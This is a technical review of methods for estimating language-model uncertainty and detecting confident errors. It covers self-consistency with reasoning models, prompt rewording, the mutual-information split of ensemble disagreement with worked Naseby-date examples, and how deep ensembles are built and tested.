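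Estimates of how common confident errors are depend on the denominator. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, gave the same output in all ten samples for about 12% of its false answers to a set of reading questions. Ding's 48% for GPT-4.1 is instead the share of high-agreement answers that were wrong, which is more relevant to someone looking at ten matching answers. Estimates also depend on the sampling settings. In *HACK* (2025), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 produced more errors that counted as certain.

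Long answers add another problem, because a model's first mistake becomes part of the text it continues from. If a biography wrongly says someone studied in Vienna, a sentence about her Viennese professors will seem natural. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers by four small Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the claim that began the run. There were also nearly four times as many follow-on claims (10,900 against 2,858). Chakrabarti found that the model's token entropy rose at the first mistake but halved within one token, while its divergence from a larger reference model took three to five tokens to halve. A detector that looks for uncertainty may therefore flag the start of a run of errors and miss most of the rest.

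### Models that reason before they answer

Current models usually write out a chain of reasoning before answering, so two samples can reason quite differently. If they still reach the same answer, that might be stronger evidence than agreement between short answers, as it would be for two people who had worked independently.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how reasoning affects a model's mistakes. Qwen3 models can answer with reasoning on or off using the same parameters, so differences in training do not confound the comparison. Althoubi drew eight samples per question from models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics, science and general questions, and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. For example, if a model's four wrong answers are 12, 12, 12 and 15, three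 of the six possible pairs match, so the probability is 0.5.

Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, the probability of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Individual comparisons were noisy, but the pattern also held in all nine comparisons that could be restricted to questions the model got wrong at least twice in each setting.

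Reasoning also cut the average share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%. A user of a reasoning model will therefore see fewer questions where most samples are wrong, but when the model is wrong, its samples are less likely to reveal the error. Thresholds also do not carry over between the two settings. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher probability for the final answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on.

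*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) suggests that the useful variation between samples is in which chain of reasoning the model writes, rather than in its confidence when it states the answer. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut off each chain three-quarters of the way through, let the model write a new ending, and checked whether it reached the same answer. Right answers came back more often than wrong ones in every combination of five reasoning models and four problem sets. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on olympiad-level science problems, right answers came back 66% of the time and wrong answers 22%.

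They then gave more weight in the vote to answers that came back. If a question has only two possible answers, and c and w are the rates at which right and wrong answers come back, the right answer wins the weighted vote in the long run when its share of the original samples is greater than

w / (c + w)

With rates of 66% and 22%, this is about 25%, whereas an ordinary majority vote requires more than 50%. The method can therefore recover some right answers that are in the minority. But Iwase and colleagues calculated these rates only on problems where the original samples included at least one right and one wrong answer. The rates don't cover unanimous errors, and an error that came back every time would keep its full weight.

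*How Language Models Fail* (2026) similarly distinguishes "persistent" failures, which show up as disagreement between samples, from "committed" ones, in which a model can give the same wrong answer each time. For committed failures, it instead examines how token probabilities change within a single chain. In an example from *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a very small model's samples agreed on a wrong answer to a mathematics question, while its hidden activations resembled those that go with uncertainty. This is only one example, so it does not show that such cases are common.

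### Asking in other words

Repeated sampling holds the prompt fixed, but a user can also reword the question. Each wording has its own predictive distribution, even though the parameters are the same. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to 1643 when the prompt is "When was the Battle of Naseby?", but 0.9 to 1645 when the prompt is "In which year did Charles I lose at Naseby?" Sampling either prompt alone would suggest confidence. Pooling equal numbers of answers from both gives an almost even split and an entropy of 0.69.

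In *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (2024), Feng, Htut and colleagues built a detector called DiverseAgentEntropy on this idea. It generates varied questions that all require the same fact and gives each question to a separate copy of the same model. When two copies' answers differ, the method shows each copy the other's question and answer, and each may keep or revise its own answer. The method then calculates the entropy of the final answers, giving less weight to copies that changed their answers often. It ranked errors better than methods that repeat one wording, with gains of 3.8% to 7.5% on three sets of questions.

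Feng and colleagues prove that the copies converge on the model's own knowledge if the model knows the answer and the exchanges usually move the copies closer to it. They also looked at 50 questions whose answers the model definitely did not know. The copies failed to agree on 36% of these, settled on "I don't know" for 54%, and settled on a wrong answer for 10%.

Kim and colleagues studied more directly which errors rewording can expose. They took questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, two small open models, had answered wrongly, and asked them again with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings. The instructions either asked only for an answer or also allowed the model to say that it did not know. With about ten rewordings, the errors divided as follows:

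| Instructions | Right at least once | Never right, but admits uncertainty at least once | Wrong and confident every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 2% | 36% |
| "I don't know" also allowed | 64% | 32% | 4% |

The 62% overstates how much rewording helps. The variations included different temperatures, so some of these errors would have appeared with ordinary repeated sampling. The figure also requires only one right answer per question, and on the typical question in this group, only 13% to 17% of the rewordings produced one. At a rate of 15%, ten independent rewordings would include a right answer about 80% of the time, but a majority vote would nearly always miss it. Rewording is therefore better at flagging possible mistakes than at correcting them.

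Allowing the model to say "I don't know" had a more striking effect, cutting the confident, persistent errors from 36% to 4%. This takes almost no effort to try, though a question stopped counting as such an error if the model admitted ignorance on just one of ten rewordings. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed, on average, half of the errors that remained.

Rewording a prompt cannot expose a misconception that a model repeats under every wording, because the same parameters produce every answer. But another model may not share the misconception. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B was unanimously wrong.

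## How to measure disagreement between several models

If one model always dates the Battle of Naseby to 1643 and another always dates it to 1645, at least one of them is wrong. Sampling either model alone would not reveal this. Researchers obtain sets of models in many ways, but most compare the models with the same calculation. It splits the entropy of the models' combined prediction into the average entropy of their individual predictions and a remainder that comes from their disagreement.

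### Splitting the entropy of a pooled prediction

Suppose M ensemble members each give a distribution, p₁ to p_M, over the possible answers to one question. The average of these distributions is the pooled prediction, p̄. Its entropy is

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ KL(p_m‖p̄)

where both sums run over the members. To see why, imagine picking a member at random, drawing an answer from it, and penalising the pooled prediction by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that answer. Overall, the answers follow p̄, so the average penalty is H(p̄). When the answer comes from member m, the average penalty is H(p_m) + KL(p_m‖p̄), just as a model's average penalty is the entropy of the truth plus the gap. Averaging over the members gives the formula.

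The last term is the *mutual information* between the answer and the choice of member. It measures how much learning which member will give the answer reduces uncertainty about that answer, on average. Some papers call it the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is zero only if all the members give the same distribution. *CUSP* (Yu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) notes that it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of members or of the number of possible answers, whichever is smaller.

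An example with four members and two possible answers shows how the split works. The entropies below are in bits (logarithms to base 2), so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit instead of 0.69 nats.

| Probability of 1643 from each member | Pooled probability | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
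| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

In the top row every member is undecided, while in the middle row two members are nearly sure of 1643 and two of 1645. The pooled prediction is the same in both. Someone who draws ten answers from each member and mixes all forty together will see about twenty of each date either way, and no analysis of the mixture can show which row it came from. To tell the rows apart, she needs to record which member gave each answer, because each member in the middle row will usually repeat one year nine or ten times out of ten.

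In the bottom row, all four members assign nearly all their probability to the same wrong year. The total entropy is low and the mutual information is zero, yet each member's gap from the truth is 4.3 bits. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that mutual information does not detect ignorance that all the members share.

Many papers call the average member entropy "aleatoric", as *CoE* (2026) does for groups of language models. That label is reliable only if the members' own distributions are close to the truth. In the top row, the date of the battle is not a matter of chance, so the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero and the whole bit of average entropy comes from the members' shared ignorance.

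Using too few members makes the disagreement look smaller than it is. With one member, the mutual information is zero for every question, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) notes, because there is nothing to compare. If half of the models that training might have produced are 95% sure of 1643, and the other half are 95% sure of 1645, the mutual information across all of them is 0.71 bits. Two models picked at random will favour the same year half the time, so the average estimate from two members is only 0.36 bits. To correct for this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues multiply the estimate from S members by S/(S − 1). Doubling the two-member estimate gives exactly the right average in this example, but the correction is approximate in general. It also assumes that the members are independent draws, which was not quite true of the models they used.

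### From choosing training data to labelling uncertainty

The calculation became popular through *active learning*, in which a program chooses the examples that a person should label next. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) describes how to choose the example whose label would most reduce the entropy of the posterior over parameters. Calculating that reduction directly is usually impractical, because the program would have to update the posterior for every possible label of every candidate, and then find the entropy of a distribution over many parameters.

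"Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning" (Houlsby et al., 2011) measures disagreement using the mutual information between an example's label and the model's parameters. Mutual information is symmetric, so learning the label reduces uncertainty about the parameters by exactly as much, on average, as learning the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label. The second quantity is easier to compute because a label has only a few possible values. It equals the total entropy of the label minus the average entropy under each parameter setting. The method is called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because it picks examples on which individual parameter settings give confident but conflicting predictions.

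Subtracting the average entropy is important because a program that chose examples by total entropy alone might keep requesting the results of coin tosses, which stay unpredictable no matter how many it collects.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used the two terms as measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They tested the split on artificial data whose noise varied with the input, with many data points in three regions and few in between. The mutual information was highest where data were scarce, while the total entropy did not identify those regions. They then used each measure to choose new training data for 150 rounds. Choosing by mutual information led to better predictions on two of three problems and made little difference on the third.

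For numerical predictions, they gave a matching split based on the law of total variance:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

Suppose two models forecast tomorrow's temperature, one predicting 10 degrees and the other 14, each with a standard deviation of 2. The average variance is 4. Each mean is 2 degrees from their midpoint, so the variance of the means, which measures disagreement, is also 4. The total variance is 8. If both models instead predicted 12 degrees with a variance of 8, the total would be the same, but none of it would come from disagreement. Variances are in squared units, so Depeweg and colleagues suggest taking the square root of the total, here about 2.8 degrees, although the square roots of the two parts do not add up to that figure.

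### What to compare when the answers are text

Disagreement is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions, because every model assigns probabilities to the same few options. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (Balabanov and Linander, 2024) uses such questions because each answer is a single token. With free text, researchers have to decide what counts as an answer, and they have compared models on tokens, whole sequences and meanings.

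Members can be compared token by token by giving them all the same preceding text and applying the split into mutual information and average member entropy to their next-token distributions. This uses exact probabilities, so there is no sampling error at any given position, but the members must have the same vocabulary. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, tried this on ensembles of image-captioning models. Across four types of model, mutual information correlated weakly with hallucinated content (0.27 to 0.36), as did average member entropy (0.13 to 0.30).

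Token comparisons also pick up differences in wording. If one member always answers "1645" and another always answers "It took place in 1645", they disagree by a full bit on the first token, although they agree on the date.

When models are compared on whole sequences, there are too many possible sequences to list. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, therefore estimated the entropies from the outputs to which the ensemble assigned the highest probability. They also divided by length, because longer outputs tend to have higher entropy.

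We can pool the members in two ways, which can give different results. Suppose we ask who commanded Parliament's army at Naseby. One member always answers "Oliver Cromwell". The other always answers "Thomas Fairfax", and would put "Fairfax" after any first name. Averaging the probabilities of whole answers gives each name a probability of one half. Averaging the next-token probabilities at every step gives "Oliver Fairfax" a probability of one quarter, though neither member would produce it. Only averaging the probabilities of whole answers matches the entropy split for whole answers.

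Using ten models that translated English into German, Malinin and Gales nevertheless got slightly better translations by averaging at every step than by averaging over whole sequences. The choice mattered more for detecting unsuitable inputs, such as sentences already in German. The models confidently copied these sentences, so total entropy was misleadingly low. It scored between 0.29 and 0.41 at ranking German inputs as more uncertain than English ones, which is worse than guessing. An approximation to the mutual information scored about 0.75 with step-by-step averaging but only about 0.42 with whole-sequence averaging. For finding poor translations of ordinary English sentences, however, total entropy did better than any measure of disagreement. Catching mistakes and catching unfamiliar inputs may therefore require different measures.

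Recent methods for large language models mostly compare the meanings of answers. They sample answers from each model, group them by meaning and count them, as semantic entropy does, but they use one set of groups for all the models. Yu and colleagues do this with ten answers from each model, and *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) applies the same split to computer programs. This works for models with different vocabularies and for services that do not provide probabilities.

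Yu and colleagues tested sets of three models on questions about images. Total entropy detected errors best for small open models, with a score of 0.76, while mutual information did best for commercial models, with 0.82. The researchers scaled both measures to run from 0 to 1 so that questions with different numbers of meanings would be comparable.

Disagreement can also be measured without grouping answers. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares the average similarity among one model's answers with their average similarity to other models' answers. A large difference between the two averages indicates disagreement. Because similarity can be a matter of degree, "1 October 1998" and "1998" can count as partly similar.

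### Why small samples exaggerate disagreement

If we estimate each member's distribution from only a few answers, the members appear to disagree even when they don't. Suppose two members both assign probability one half to 1643 and one half to 1645, so the true mutual information is zero. We draw two answers from each.

A member's two answers match half the time, which gives an estimated entropy of 0 bits, and differ half the time, which gives 1 bit. The estimated average member entropy is therefore 0.5 bits in expectation, although the true value is 1 bit.

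The four pooled answers can split in three ways:

| Split of the four answers | Probability | Estimated total entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 3 to 1 | 1/2 | 0.81 |
| 2 to 2 | 3/8 | 1 |

The expected total entropy is 0.78 bits. Subtracting 0.5 leaves an expected mutual information of 0.28 bits between two members that are identical.

The entropy of the pooled answers and the entropy of each model's answers both come out too low, as McCabe and colleagues found with single models. But the pool has twice as many answers as each model, so its entropy is underestimated less, and the difference between the two entropies comes out too high. Averaging over many questions does not help, because the estimated difference can never be negative, so the errors do not cancel.

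A standard approximation for the bias, with K possible answers, M members and n answers from each, is

(K − 1)(M − 1) / (2nM)

in nats. With two answers, two members and ten samples each, this is 0.025 nats, or about 0.04 bits, which is small. With five equally likely answers and five members, it is 0.16 nats, or nearly a quarter of a bit. The bias grows with the number of possible answers, so an open-ended question can appear to cause more disagreement than a yes-or-no question when the members agree equally well on both.

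If a service reveals token probabilities, using them avoids much of this problem. Otherwise, one can repeatedly shuffle the answers to a question at random among the members and recalculate the mutual information each time. Shuffling removes any real link between members and answers, so the average of these values shows how much apparent disagreement comes from sampling alone.

### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

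Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than lack of knowledge. Their main example amounts to comparing two coins. The first is the trick coin, which has either two heads or two tails. The second could have any chance of heads from 0 to 1, and the forecaster considers every value equally likely. She knows less about the second coin, since for the first she has ruled out everything but the two extremes. Yet the mutual information is 1 bit for the trick coin and only 0.28 bits for the second. The second coin's remaining 0.72 bits of uncertainty count as aleatoric, although she has no evidence that the coin is random at all.

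These values make sense because Houlsby and colleagues were asking how much one would learn from the next observation. One toss resolves the uncertainty about the trick coin but reveals little about the other coin, though a thousand tosses would reveal a lot.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* makes a similar point more generally. It accepts that mutual information can be a very poor estimate of how far a model's uncertainty would fall in the long run, because it relies on the model's own predictions of future data. In the paper's simulations with simple models, mutual information was a better guide to how much one more observation would reveal about the parameters than to this long-run reduction. This may explain why it was better than total entropy at choosing training data, even in tests where total entropy estimated the long-run reduction more accurately. These results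 support using mutual information for active learning, but they don't answer most of the criticism of using it to measure how ignorant a model is.

Wimmer and colleagues also object that the measure depends on where the members' probabilities lie, as well as on how far apart they are. Two members that give an answer probabilities of 45% and 55% have a mutual information of 0.007 bits, while two that give it 85% and 95% have 0.021 bits. This objection seems weaker to me than the first, because under a logarithmic penalty a change of ten percentage points matters more near certainty.

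*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that the right measure follows from the penalty for a bad prediction. A logarithmic penalty leads to entropy, and squared error leads to variance. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) also builds its measures from such penalties.

The criticism of adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together is harder to answer. A learner that has seen no data should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both have the same maximum, subtracting one from the other leaves no aleatoric uncertainty, even when the outcome is a coin toss. In practice, the average member entropy, which is meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty, also includes some epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks to classify images and found that this average fell as they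 added training data, although the images were no less noisy. When they shrank pictures of handwritten digits to 3 by 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply, but the ensemble's mutual information stayed very low.

None of the alternatives removes every difficulty. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) responds to the criticism by measuring uncertainty separately for each possible answer. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, use a version based on variance, partly because they consider mutual information over all of a language model's parameters impossible to estimate in practice. Variance depends only on the distance between the members' probabilities, which meets the objection about location. But the trick coin still scores higher (0.25) than the coin the forecaster knows nothing about (0.083).

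Disagreement can also be measured by averaging the divergence between every pair of members. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that this average can become unstable, because the divergence has no upper limit when one member gives an answer almost no probability. If the probabilities are estimated from ten samples each, the average is infinite whenever one member gave an answer that another never did. Mutual information avoids this by comparing each member with the pool, which includes that member's own answers.

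Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prefer a measure with a direct link to the gap from the truth. They pool the members by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling. The average divergence from this pool to the members, which they call the geometric spread, then satisfies

average gap of the members = gap of the pool + spread

When two members favour 1643 and two favour 1645, the spread is 1.2 bits. The members' average gap must therefore be at least 1.2 bits, whatever the truth is, though the pool's gap could still be zero. In tests, the geometric spread and mutual information followed similar trends as models got larger.

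A measure only has to rank questions usefully to help choose which answers a person should check, and mutual information often does. Wimmer and colleagues' objections matter most when someone takes the split literally, for instance by concluding that 72% of a model's uncertainty is irreducible.

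## Training independent networks: deep ensembles

The most direct way to learn whether training could have produced a different answer is to train the model again. A *deep ensemble* is a set of neural networks with the same design and training data but different random starting points. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) as an easier alternative to approximating a posterior over parameters. Gillis and Trappenberg call them the de facto gold standard for estimating uncertainty in deep learning, though most of the evidence comes from networks far smaller than large language models.

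### The recipe

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a *proper scoring rule* as the loss, the penalty that training minimises.
2. Give several networks (five by default) different random starting parameters, and train each on all the data, shuffled in its own order.
3. Optionally, add *adversarial training*, which also trains each network on slightly altered inputs.
4. Average the probabilities that the networks predict.

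A scoring rule grades a probability forecast after the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by giving the true probabilities. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the penalty is one minus the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If she gives heads a probability of p, her expected penalty is

0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p

This is lowest at p = 1, so the rule would train a network to assign probability 1 to an uncertain outcome. The logarithmic penalty is proper because its expected value, −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), is lowest at the true probability, p = 0.7. The *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, is also proper. The usual training loss for language models is the logarithmic penalty, so it already meets this requirement.

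Networks that predict numbers often don't meet it, because they output a single value with no error bar. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had each network output a mean μ and a variance σ², and used the penalty

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

where y is the true value. If a prediction is off by 2, claiming a variance of 1 costs 2.0, claiming 16 costs 1.5, and claiming 4, the actual squared error, costs 1.2. A common shortcut was to train several networks on squared error alone and treat the variance of their predictions as the uncertainty. On a small artificial problem, this gave worse error bars than training each network to predict its own variance.

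Deep ensembles train every network on all the data, unlike *bagging*, an older way to build ensembles. Bagging gives each member a new dataset of the original size, drawn at random from the original with replacement. The chance that a given example is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)^N for N examples, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as N grows, so each member trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Losing that data is reasonable for learners that would otherwise all reach the same solution, but neural networks reach different solutions anyway. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse.

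Adversarial training shifts each input by about 1% of its range in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains the network to predict the original label for the shifted input. It helped with handwritten digits, but with photographs of house numbers the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. The later studies below do not use it.

The last step is to average the members' predictions. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, explains that the averaged prediction never has a higher loss than the members have on average. For example, if one member gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, their logarithmic losses are 0.11 and 0.69, which average 0.40. The averaged probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36. The averaged prediction can still have a higher loss than the best member, as it does here.

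### Why a different start gives a different network

Training adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce the loss. The loss has many local minima, and the starting point affects which one training reaches. But two networks at different minima may still compute the same function. For example, renumbering a network's hidden units changes its list of parameters without changing any prediction.

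In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared networks' predictions as well as their parameters. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and counted how often two networks gave the same image different labels. Networks trained from separate starts disagreed much more than snapshots from a single training run. Separate solutions with similar accuracy are often connected by a curved path along which the loss stays low. Predictions change along this path, so equal accuracy does not show that two networks have learned the same thing.

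They also made new networks by altering the parameters of a trained one. They then showed photographs of house numbers, which match none of the ten categories, to five networks of each kind, and measured disagreement with a divergence closely related to mutual information:

| Source of the five networks | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 |
| Steps in random directions from one solution | 0.155 |
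| Snapshots from one training run | 0.153 |
| Random draws that follow how parameters varied together late in one run | 0.087 |
| Random draws that treat each parameter separately | 0.034 |

Independently trained networks disagreed with each other roughly two and a half times as much as networks produced by the best alternative method. Methods that explore a single valley of the loss landscape can therefore miss most of the disagreement that retraining would reveal.

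The starting parameters and the order of the data both contribute to differences between the trained networks. In Fort and colleagues' image networks, the starting parameters mattered more. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested language models with 300 million parameters and found that varying either one alone gave most of the benefit of an ensemble, and that varying the data order helped slightly more.

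### An ensemble is not a sample from the posterior

Training does not draw the members of an ensemble at random from the posterior over parameters. In the earlier coin example, the chance of heads was 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, with posterior probabilities of 7%, 29% and 64% after two heads. If three training runs each ended at a different setting, an ensemble would weight them equally and predict heads with a probability of 0.50, whereas the posterior average is 0.64.

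Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, describe the ensemble as a crude approximation to the posterior that puts equal weight on a few isolated points, each at a local peak. The real posterior also covers the area around each peak, so omitting it can make epistemic uncertainty look too small. They propose spreading each point into a bell curve after training, which adds a term to the estimated disagreement. Adding members would not solve the problem, because each one would still sit at a peak. According to *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, even an infinitely large ensemble would not converge to the true posterior.

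Deep ensembles have nevertheless done better in practice than many methods with a stronger claim to be Bayesian. Fort and colleagues' results suggest this is because an ensemble takes one point from each of several valleys in the loss, while the usual Bayesian approximations describe a single valley in detail. In the networks they tested, predictions differed more between valleys than within one.

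### The first tests on unfamiliar inputs

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. No answer could be right, so a good method should give high uncertainty. The entropy of the averaged prediction rose as they added networks, much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less compute and makes random changes to one network. Dropout still gave highly confident predictions for some of the letters. The ensemble's networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Retraining cannot expose this kind of error, because every network learns from the same digits.

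On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, one network had an error rate of 22.2%, an ensemble of five had 19.1% and an ensemble of ten had 18.7%. Five networks gave nearly 90% of the improvement that ten did.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran a broader comparison of how well methods cope when the test data differ from the training data. They compared ensembles of ten networks with a single network, dropout, temperature adjustment and several approximations to the posterior. The tests covered three kinds of data:

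- For images, they applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of intensity.
- For text, they trained a small network to sort posts from ten online discussion groups, then gave it posts from ten other groups and sentences from an unrelated collection.
- For advertising, they used 37 million records of whether people clicked on an ad, and replaced a growing share of the entries with random ones.

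Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the data moved further from the training set. Ensembles performed best on most measures. In the text test, only ensembles were consistently more uncertain about posts from the new groups. Adjusting the temperature on familiar data worked well for similar data but failed under larger changes. On the altered ad records, it gave worse probabilities than no adjustment.

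An approximate Bayesian method, however, did best on handwritten digits, and dropout gave better probabilities than ensembles when more than 60% of the ad entries were random. Ensembles kept improving as networks were added, up to 50, but five networks gave most of the gain.

Some of the ensembles' advantage may come from better calibration rather than from disagreement among their members. Gillis and Trappenberg cite findings that the gap between ensembles and other methods narrows once each member is calibrated, and that tests on familiar data overstate the gains unless researchers control for calibration.

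### From classifying to writing

Ovadia and colleagues' networks only chose among fixed categories. Xiao and Wang, whose captioning ensembles showed a weak correlation between disagreement and hallucination, also tested whether disagreement could prevent errors while a model writes. They used five-model ensembles and a procedure called beam search, which extends several partial sentences at once and keeps the most probable ones. They changed the score of each partial sentence to

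log probability − λ × uncertainty

so that a larger λ steers the caption away from words about which the models are uncertain.

With one type of captioning model, penalising disagreement cut the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image from 5.5% to 3.6%. The captions mentioned only 11% fewer objects in total, so saying less does not fully explain the improvement. Penalising the average entropy of the ensemble members instead cut the share to 4.1%, but 28% of the captions became generic statements, such as that there was no image to describe, compared with under 5% with the disagreement penalty. Average entropy is also high where many words would be suitable, so penalising it pushes the model towards stock phrases.

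Results were weaker when the models described tables in words. A small penalty raised the share of faithful sentences from 79% to 84%, but a larger one brought it back down to 80%, and the share of fluent sentences fell from 92% to 73%. Each figure comes from 100 sentences, so the differences in faithfulness could easily be due to chance.

### Would one larger network do as well?

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many parameters as one, so it might be fairer to compare it with a single larger network. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters (pattern detectors) in their image networks and found no improvement under medium or large distortions. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) examined the question more thoroughly in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* and reached a different conclusion.

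Abe and colleagues first asked whether disagreement between members contains information that a single network's uncertainty lacks. Members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, as expected, but each member was also less certain about those images. When they compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, the disagreement was nearly the same. Exact Bayesian inference would produce more disagreement on the unfamiliar images, which is another reason not to treat the members as draws from the posterior.

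They then compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network that had about the same Brier score. Both improved on a single small network, largely on the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a newly collected set. Across many designs, ensembles also performed about as well on unfamiliar data as one would predict for a single network that did equally well on familiar data.

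Abe and colleagues accept that an ensemble beats its own members. They also accept that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, which may explain why doubling the filters did not help. They conclude that ensembles are a convenient way to get better predictions and that a good enough single network would have the same benefits.

This is a strong objection to using ensembles for image classification, but it may be weaker for language models. Most images in these tests have one right label, so a network's uncertainty mostly reflects what it has not learned. A question with several right answers can make every member of an ensemble uncertain, even if they have all learned the subject perfectly. A larger network still gives only one predictive distribution, which cannot separate these two sources of uncertainty. Disagreement between networks helped to separate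 them in Depeweg and colleagues' artificial data.

In a related 2026 study, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared one large language model with an ensemble of smaller ones that had the same total number of parameters, to see which predicted text better. Their fitted trends suggest that the ensemble becomes more competitive as the total grows. They compared only predictive accuracy, so any information from disagreement between the models would be an extra benefit.

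### Does disagreement vanish in large networks?

Large networks may also agree with one another even when they lack the information to predict well. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts from the fact that averaging predictions within groups of models reduces the disagreement between groups. In the earlier example about the date of the Battle of Naseby, half the models gave 1643 a probability of 95% and half gave 1645 a probability of 95%, for a mutual information of 0.71 bits. If we put these models into random groups, average the predictions within each group, and treat each group as one ensemble member, the mutual information falls to 0.36 bits with groups of two and 0.16 bits with groups of four. Very large groups would all predict 50% for each year and would not disagree.

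The total entropy stays at 1 bit throughout. Grouping moves uncertainty from the disagreement term to the average member entropy, which many papers would label aleatoric. It adds no information about the battle, but the calculation now counts uncertainty about the date as if the date were random, like the result of a coin toss.

Kirsch suggests that something similar happens inside a wide network, whose many internal units may act like an ensemble that the network averages before it answers. Several experiments fit this idea:

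- Kirsch divided 24 image networks into groups of increasing size. Disagreement between the groups fell, and it became slightly worse at identifying unfamiliar images.
- Among small digit-reading networks, wider ones disagreed less, although their accuracy was about the same.
- Kirsch extracted ten different sub-networks from one wide network by switching off parts of it. They disagreed almost as much as separately trained networks.

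Kirsch notes that these results do not prove the explanation. It is also unclear whether lower disagreement does any practical harm, because the wider digit networks disagreed less but were slightly better at recognising unfamiliar images.

Less disagreement is not necessarily a fault. Larger models usually know more, so they should have less to disagree about. What matters is whether disagreement shrinks faster than error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this in several families of language models, including some whose members differ only in their random seeds. They found that disagreement falls roughly as

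N^(−γ)

where N is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. At these rates, a model with ten times as many parameters would have 17% to 37% less disagreement.

The error that members share fell faster than their disagreement as models grew. In one family, trained on C4, a large collection of web text, the fitted rates imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces disagreement by 31% and shared error by 42%, so disagreement would account for a growing share of the average model's gap from the truth. Disagreement also fell more slowly on tokens that were hard to predict. These results make the kind of collapse Kirsch describes less worrying, at least for next-token prediction.

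However, they depend on an estimate of how unpredictable text would be to a perfect model, which nobody knows exactly. They are also averages over many tokens, so they can't show whether the members share a misconception on a particular question. Some shared error remained at every size.

### What an ensemble of language models would cost

A deep ensemble of five networks needs five times the computation, memory and storage of one. This matters little for a small image classifier. For a large language model, each fully independent member needs its own *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. This stage uses most of the computation. Every question must also go through all the members.

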